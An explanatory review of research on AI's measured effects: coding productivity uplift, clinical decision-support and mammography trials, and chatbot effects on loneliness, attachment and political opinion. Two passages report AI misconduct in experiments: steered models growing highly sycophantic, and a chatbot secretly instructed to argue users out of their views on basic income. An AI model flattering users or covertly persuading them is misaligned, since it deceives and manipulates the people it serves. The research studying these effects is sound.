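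METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates. On average, the two were within a factor of two to three of each other, and their logarithms had a correlation of 0.83. However, the human estimates were also guesses about how long work would have taken without AI, and developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged the difference AI made. GPT-5's estimate was higher in most cases. Several employees also estimated their own time savings on particular days, and all gave lower figures than the method did.

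The study's author calls the factors "soft upper bounds" on the gain in productivity, for several reasons besides GPT-5's high estimates. People specialize, so they would have done their own work faster than the generic engineer whom GPT-5 had in mind. They also do other things all day. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and then spends four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a factor of 2.5 rather than 4. (The bound is soft partly because a person might save even more time on work outside Claude Code, which the transcripts do not cover.)

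People also used Claude Code for work they would not otherwise have done. One employee reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they would not otherwise have written 3.5 of them. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take without AI. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, including interactive dashboards, documentation and extra testing.

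Epoch AI, a research group, applied the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The code shows what engineers produced, but not how long they worked. Three models estimated how long each of 7,524 accepted pull requests would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then totaled the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they were active. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals were at least 24 hours.

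The share had been 2% a year earlier, but that was about two days out of 101. It was about 1% in the second half of 2025, which had far more days to count, so the rise does not depend on those two days. The 8% is less certain. The three models' rankings of pull requests by size were very similar, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day with an estimate of 25 hours from one model could have an estimate of 10 hours from another. Epoch treats the estimates only as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

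### Three measures of uplift

In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes three things that "AI makes me more productive" could mean. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours that one item of work takes before and after AI arrives, let x₀ and x₁ be the number of items of each kind that a person chooses to do, and let u be the value of the whole set. Summing over the kinds of work,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

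uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

The first formula measures how much AI speeds up the work the person used to do. The last measures how much longer the person's present work would take without AI. The transcript studies estimate roughly this second quantity, but only for the part of the work that uses AI.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends half the day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

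Her old tasks would now take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 8/6, or +33%. Her new tasks would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI and now take 8, an uplift of 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, or +41%.

The three measures move apart when AI changes relative costs more. In METR's extreme case, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour afterwards:

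| | Simple case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request, before and after | 1 and ½ | 5 and 1 |
| Daily output before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Daily output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

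#### Why value lies in between

In the simple case, the engineer could use AI to do more of her old mix of tasks. Eight hours would then give her 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, a third more of each and so a third more value. She chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value can't be lower than the uplift on her old tasks.

The upper limit follows from what she could have done before AI. Her new mix would have taken 12 hours, so in eight hours she could have produced two-thirds of it, which is 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. She chose to produce four of each instead, so two-thirds of the new mix is worth no more than the old mix, and the full new mix is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one. Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s to work out how much a change in prices affects the cost of living.

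The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and that doubling every task doubles the value. The first assumption fails if people are wrong about where AI helps, or if their incentives differ from what the employer values. Suppose the manager counts pull requests, so the engineer spends seven hours producing fourteen of them and one hour writing a document. Uplift on new tasks is 15/8, or +88%, but the value of her work is √14 ≈ 3.74, about 6% less than before AI. People also spend time learning tools that may help only later, and there is no standard way to divide a job into tasks.

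In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain was larger for speed than for value. METR had expected this, because people asked about speed may think of the tasks they do now.

### Tasks worth doing only because AI made them cheap

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that adds little value and that people take on only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from an analogy in Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, in which AI lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota rather than making all cars cheaper. A driver who then switches to the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the original price difference.

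Suppose a dashboard would take an analyst 40 hours to build by hand and takes half an hour with AI. The dashboard is worth about as much to her as two hours of her ordinary work, so she would never have built it before. Now she builds one with AI and spends the other seven and a half hours of her eight-hour day on her usual work, without AI. The day's output would have taken 47.5 hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is nearly six times. That output is worth as much as 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 ordinary hours, so the uplift in value is 19%. The uplift on old tasks is zero, because AI didn't speed up anything she used to do.

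The analyst's choices show only that the dashboard is worth more than half an hour of her time and less than 40 hours. A transcript can give a rough idea of those limits, but not of where the value lies between them. Tasks like this aren't necessarily trivial, since a small tool that removes a daily annoyance could be worth nearly all the hours it would have taken to write. And if the analyst hadn't built the dashboard before because she lacked the skill, her not building it is little evidence of its worth.

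Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps, each of which would once have taken months. He had been doing almost no such work before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him, even though the gain can feel enormous. They think such tasks may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity growth remains modest.

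### From tasks to the whole economy

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% a year relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, in a competitive economy without distortions, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain times the activity's weight in the economy. If AI raises productivity by 1% in tasks that take up 10% of working time, output rises by about 0.1%.

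This is an approximation for small changes, and a fivefold speed-up is not small. The logarithm in Anthropic's formula extends it to large ones by assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task as it gets faster. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily one task can replace another. If AI makes a share s of a person's work β times as fast, Cunningham's formula is

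output with AI / output without AI = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1)]^(1/(ε−1))

With s = 10%, β = 5 and ε = 2, this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, a gain of 40%. Other values of ε give very different answers for the same speed-up:

| How tasks combine | ε | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in fixed proportions | 0 | 8.7% |
| Time shares stay constant, as Anthropic assumed | 1 | 17.5% |
| Fairly easy to substitute | 2 | 40% |
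| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 400% |

In the first row, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach the class. In the last row, the person does only the work that AI speeds up. Anthropic tested different elasticities in its January report. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain fell to 0.7–0.9 points a year, or 0.6–0.8 after correcting for failed tasks. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no correction, it rose to 2.2–2.6 points.

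These calculations all assume that the fivefold speed-up applies to the whole of each O*NET task. METR disputes this and thinks Anthropic's result is probably too high, because each O*NET task covers many different jobs and people bring Claude the ones it does best. The weights in Anthropic's sum might be expected to have the opposite effect, because they describe how people worked before AI, and measuring uplift on old tasks gives too low a figure.

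One such task covers invoices, reports, memos and letters. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on it, one of them writing memos that summarize source material, which Claude lets her do five times as fast, and nine on documents that Claude does not speed up. The same work now takes 9.2 hours, a saving of 8%. But only the memos appear in Claude's logs, so Anthropic's method would record a saving of 80% and apply it to all ten hours. If she then fills the spare time with extra memos, her total hours on documents stay at ten, as Hulten's theorem with constant time shares would lead one to expect, so the error would not show up in the data.

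METR points out that with enough shifting of this kind, a huge speed-up in the logs could go with a tiny gain in value. To find out how much shifting there is, researchers need to know which tasks people would still do if they took longer. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would still do without AI, or making the AI slower to respond and seeing which requests disappear. If users abandon a task when it takes five more minutes, it was worth at most five minutes more to them than the time they were already spending, even if it would have taken hours by hand.

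## Clinical trials: better decisions and patient outcomes

In medicine, as in office work, AI can improve something easy to measure without visibly improving what people care about. Better advice to a clinician makes a patient healthier only if the clinician acts on it, the treatment works, and the patient would not have recovered anyway. Outcomes such as death are also slow to appear and often rare, so researchers frequently settle for an easier intermediate measure, such as how many errors clinicians make. Mant (2001), in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, notes that measures of what clinicians do respond more to the quality of care. Outcomes matter more in themselves, but they also depend on things like nutrition and poverty.

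Researchers have measured how AI Consult affects both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and handle everything from coughs to chest pain. AI Consult checks their work. As a clinician fills in a patient's electronic record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

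### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a one-month induction period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

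OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and all but one author worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much this could have biased the result. But the result reflects the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it, which included coaching and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues. In the first month, before the campaign, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval from a 3% rise to an 11% fall.

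The raters also saw only the records, so if a clinician told a patient when to come back but didn't write it down, a rater may have counted the advice as missing. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note from clinicians who had it was about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

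*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility directly in Nigeria, with a different tool. In the study, 21 community health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions without knowing which was which. Academic physicians working only from the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

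After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect a significantly larger share of real cases. The health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, so the study does not prove that Penda's raters were wrong. It does show that records can get better ratings when the decisions in them have barely improved.

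### What happened to the patients

Korom and colleagues also reported how patients felt eight days after a visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of the answers were missing.

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to measure outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Each clinician's patients were all in the same group, which makes this a cluster-randomized trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.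 The trial's protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), came out the month before enrolment began, which made it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem, ranging from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

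Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish whether AI raised or lowered the odds of failure.

Adjustment can reverse a result if the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. Suppose AI cuts failures by a fifth everywhere, from 3.0% to 2.4% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1.0% to 0.8% at another. If 80% of the AI group but only 40% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates are

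with AI: 0.8 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 2.08%

without AI: 0.4 × 3.0% + 0.6 × 1.0% = 1.80%

The AI group looks worse even though AI helped at both clinics. The real groups were also uneven. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, and another supplied 2% and 13%. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the estimate then depends on the statistical model as well as the random assignment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the AI group had more failures.

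The intermediate measures improved again. Physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's records, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. These comparisons involved far fewer patients, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

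#### Safety

Neither Penda study found a case in which the tool's advice had harmed a patient. Across both groups in the trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and 6 died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these outcomes to AI Consult. Even with no such harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600, since the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients.

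Bad advice was more common than harm. The trial's reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 red-alert messages to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Penda's staff had found none in an audit of 100 cases from that version's early months. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of 100 cases would almost never find zero by chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, unless the tool's advice had since become worse.

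### Why no benefit was visible

#### Too few patients

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Suppose AI Consult reduces treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984] / (0.020 − 0.016)² ≈ 17,300

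The trial had about 4,700 in each. It had planned for a much bigger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%.

The formula also treats every patient as independent, but patients who see the same clinician share that clinician's habits, so each additional one provides less new information. The required number therefore has to be multiplied by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, and each group needs about 33,000 patients. Under those assumptions, the actual trial had only about an 18% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

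Running the trial for longer would not have solved this. As each clinician sees more patients, the information they contribute approaches that of 1/ρ independent patients. If ρ is 0.01, that limit is 100, so the 52 clinicians in the AI group could not provide as much information as 5,200 independent patients, however many people they saw. A trial large enough to detect the effect would need several times as many clinicians as Penda employs. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

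#### Errors that seldom change outcomes

A fall to 1.6% may be optimistic. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the rate would go from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 46,000 patients in each group to detect that difference, before allowing for clustering.

Most errors in primary care probably do not make a patient visibly worse within two weeks. The 2025 study's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI. In the trial, only 2% of patients without AI had a treatment failure. If those rates applied to the same patients, at least 96% of the errors led to no recorded failure. The likely reason is that many conditions seen in primary care go away on their own, as one of the trial's authors says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world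 primary care trial* (2026).

The outcome measure may also penalize good care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Someone who wanted an antibiotic and rightly didn't get one may look for one at another clinic. If such patients return with symptoms that would have cleared up in a few more days, a trial that counts return visits could record better prescribing as failure.

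#### Too short a follow-up

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether treating high blood pressure prevents a stroke. A longer trial would show such a benefit only if AI Consult had changed the care of people with long-term conditions, and there is little sign that it did. Clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

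#### Little or no effect

The tool may also have done very little for patients' health. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the trial's reviewers examined, and ignored nearly a quarter. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. In the 2025 study, the effect on treatment errors was small until Penda began its campaign.

Clinicians in the control group had probably also used AI before. Penda had introduced the earlier version in 2024, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 study ended four days before the trial began. During that study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. This suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, their patients would have benefited from AI even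 though it was switched off, and the trial would have understated its effect.

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the interval makes it unlikely that AI Consult had an effect that large. A reduction of 10% or 20% remains quite possible, as does no reduction. Because AI Consult costs four cents per patient to run, even a small reduction could be worthwhile.

### Breast screening in Sweden

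A much larger trial in Sweden used an intermediate measure with a closer link to health. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial.

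The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes them as more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. The detection rates in the first row come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that also covers the trial's earlier results.

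| Measure | With AI | Standard | What it shows about health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | More women can have early treatment, though some may not need it |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Screening misses a smaller share, but finding harmless cancers also raises this figure |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Fewer dangerous cancers may have been missed |
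| Deaths from breast cancer | Not measured | Not measured | Whether screening with AI saves more lives |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did so narrowly. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, roughly eleven times as many as this one had, to show that a true 12% reduction was not due to chance.

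The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly, but this is weaker evidence about health. This share is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% with AI. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the share would still have been about 78%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening.

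Because the women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Apart from chance, the other 1.2 must be cancers that standard screening would have found later or that nobody would ever have noticed. Finding a cancer earlier means earlier treatment, which may save a woman's life, but finding one that nobody would have noticed, known as overdiagnosis, means she is treated for something that would never have made her ill.

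An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Successful early detection would find such cancers, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause illness. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". If she is right, the trial is encouraging about deaths but inconclusive, because its estimate for interval cancers is compatible with no improvement.

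### When patients ask a chatbot themselves

Good medical advice can also be lost before it affects any decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever that person would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

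When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations when users described the scenarios to the models, partly because users left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers included one. The control group had 1.76 times the users' odds of naming a relevant condition and did about as well as they did at choosing what to do.

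The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models may be better at asking for missing details, but testing a model on its own would not show whether they are, because the failures arose in conversations with participants. The participants were also acting out scenarios rather than deciding about their own symptoms, so even this trial measured their decisions without measuring any effect on their health.

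## Trials of chatbots' effects on loneliness, attachment and opinion

Researchers can't measure loneliness, attachment to a chatbot or support for a policy directly, so they mostly ask people about them. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, for example, asks about feeling left out or lacking companionship. Self-reports are less of a problem here than when METR asked developers how much time AI had saved them, because participants only have to say how they feel now. They can't know how they would have felt otherwise, but researchers can estimate this by comparing randomly assigned groups. Participants may still give the answers they think the researchers want, so some trials also observe what people do, such as whether they give money away.

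A trial that randomizes access to a chatbot measures the effect of having one. Other trials give everyone a chatbot and randomize the type of conversation, such as whether people type or speak, or whether they discuss their feelings or public policy. Others randomize a trait of the model, such as how warm it is or whether it covertly argues for a position. These last two kinds of trial can help a company design its chatbot, but they can't show whether people would be better off without one.

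### Assigned conditions and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

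Only the comparison between assigned conditions is causal. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have had worse outcomes because people who were already lonelier used it more. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a year-long survey of more than 2,000 people in which emotional isolation predicted later chatbot use about as strongly as chatbot use predicted later isolation.

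Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fully establish whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for answers from the first day can't account for that. To find out, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

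Voice and topic may still make a difference, even though the trial found no significant effects. If each text or voice group had a third of the participants, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two groups (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Adjusting for starting scores would make the trial more sensitive, but it could still miss small effects.

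### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, a Canadian trial included people without a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

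According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. The verdict on the chatbot therefore depends on the comparison condition:

| Sam compared with | Apparent effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| The same students two weeks earlier | About 2% lower |
| Writing one sentence a day | No difference |
| Texting a random student | A reduction about 7 points smaller |

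The first row is the least informative, because students may become less lonely anyway as they settle in. The journal group's results suggest that this, or simply taking part, could explain all of Sam's apparent benefit. Students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in the journal, but they were no less lonely at the end of the two weeks. A trial that measured only mood would have made the chatbot look more useful.

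Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes earlier experiments with more favourable results. In one, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. In another, GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than a journaling exercise did. The Canadian result may differ because the researchers measured loneliness after two weeks of daily use, but the experiments also used different people and models.

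Tappin also discusses a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to treat mental illness. Patients who used it improved more than patients on a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may make people feel worse. The trial therefore can't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, although waiting is a realistic alternative for patients who can't get a therapist.

To learn what chatbots do to people in general, Tappin argues, researchers need to know what chatbot use replaces. Suppose 30% of it replaces contact like that in the stranger group, and 70% replaces something about as useful as the journal. Using the Canadian figures, the average effect on the reduction in loneliness is

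0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 0 ≈ −2 points

The chatbot would then leave people slightly lonelier on average, even though it didn't harm most of them. If nobody gave up human contact to use it, the effect would be zero. The Canadian students had plenty of other people to talk to, and the researchers caution that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

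Companies can make a chatbot warmer or colder, and the effect on users may depend on how far they go. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using five versions of the openly available model Llama 3.1. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, described experiences of their own and showed more interest in the user.

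To create the versions, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the values that a model computes internally as it processes text:

steered values = ordinary values + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They made the five versions by multiplying the vector by a dose, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 is the ordinary model. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

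Written instructions could also have made the model warmer, but participants might have undone them by asking the model to behave differently. In tests with simulated users who made such requests, strongly steered models barely changed, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. Each was randomly assigned a dose and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. This table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones:

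| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to +0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to +0.10) |

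The relationship-seeking models increased attachment without a detectable gain in wellbeing. They were also more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The intervals for wellbeing are narrow, so a month with a relationship-seeking model is unlikely to be much better or worse for wellbeing than a month with a cold one. Both kinds could still improve or harm wellbeing by a similar amount relative to no chatbot.

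#### What a dose-response curve adds

A trial with two versions can measure only the difference between them, which may be misleading if the effect rises and then falls. Suppose attachment follows the curve

attachment = 40 + 12λ − 12λ²

Attachment is 40 at a dose of 0, 43 at 0.5 and 40 again at 1. A trial comparing only the ordinary model with the full dose would find no effect, although half the dose raises attachment by three points.

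The real curves for attachment also peaked at a moderate dose, around 0.5. Participants may have found the warmest model off-putting. Kirk and colleagues used another AI model to score replies, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at a dose of 0.28. If so, making a typical chatbot warmer would increase attachment up to a point, beyond which it could reduce it.

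At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Overall, the rate was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking models than for relationship-avoiding ones. The dose-response curve helped to explain why. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models but was also raised for the most relationship-avoiding model, so averaging within each group hid the pattern. Of those who said goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models, so saying goodbye may not mean the same thing at every dose.

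Steering also made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or flatter the user). Across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the model agreed with them, and the smooth curve does not prove that warmth alone caused the effect.

#### Signs of dependence

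Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the AI less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, which they treated as a possible sign of dependence. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, by one additional case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points.

This is weak evidence of clinical dependence. The classification depended only on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so a slight change counted as much as a large one. A single question measured sadness, and scores on it rose in every group in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

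The trial also fixed how much people used the AI and paid them £12 an hour. One of the main ways heavy use might harm people is by crowding out friends or sleep, which ten minutes a day is unlikely to do. To study the effect of the amount of exposure, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI. People who had used it for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had one session. But the researchers did not randomize people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the comparisons between doses.

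### Covert and open persuasion

Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's political opinions when researchers pay them to discuss a topic with it. These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, not how often people would have one without being paid to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations in one trial.

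In one trial, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study, with features like web search and voice, for four weeks before the treatment began. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them, chosen at random, used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and a random group of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

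The researchers then calculated how many people each treatment would move to the chatbot's side in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month:

| Treatment | Shift in opinion | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to +3.7 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points | +16.9 to +24.9 |

On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. The covert effect was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test for movement towards the chatbot's side.

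One reason for the gap is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, which includes these people. Random assignment to the covert version raised the share who received an argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The effect of covert persuasion was about a fifth of that of open persuasion. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open arguments.

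Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot's effect on views about social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect. The researchers had planned a later survey to measure how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

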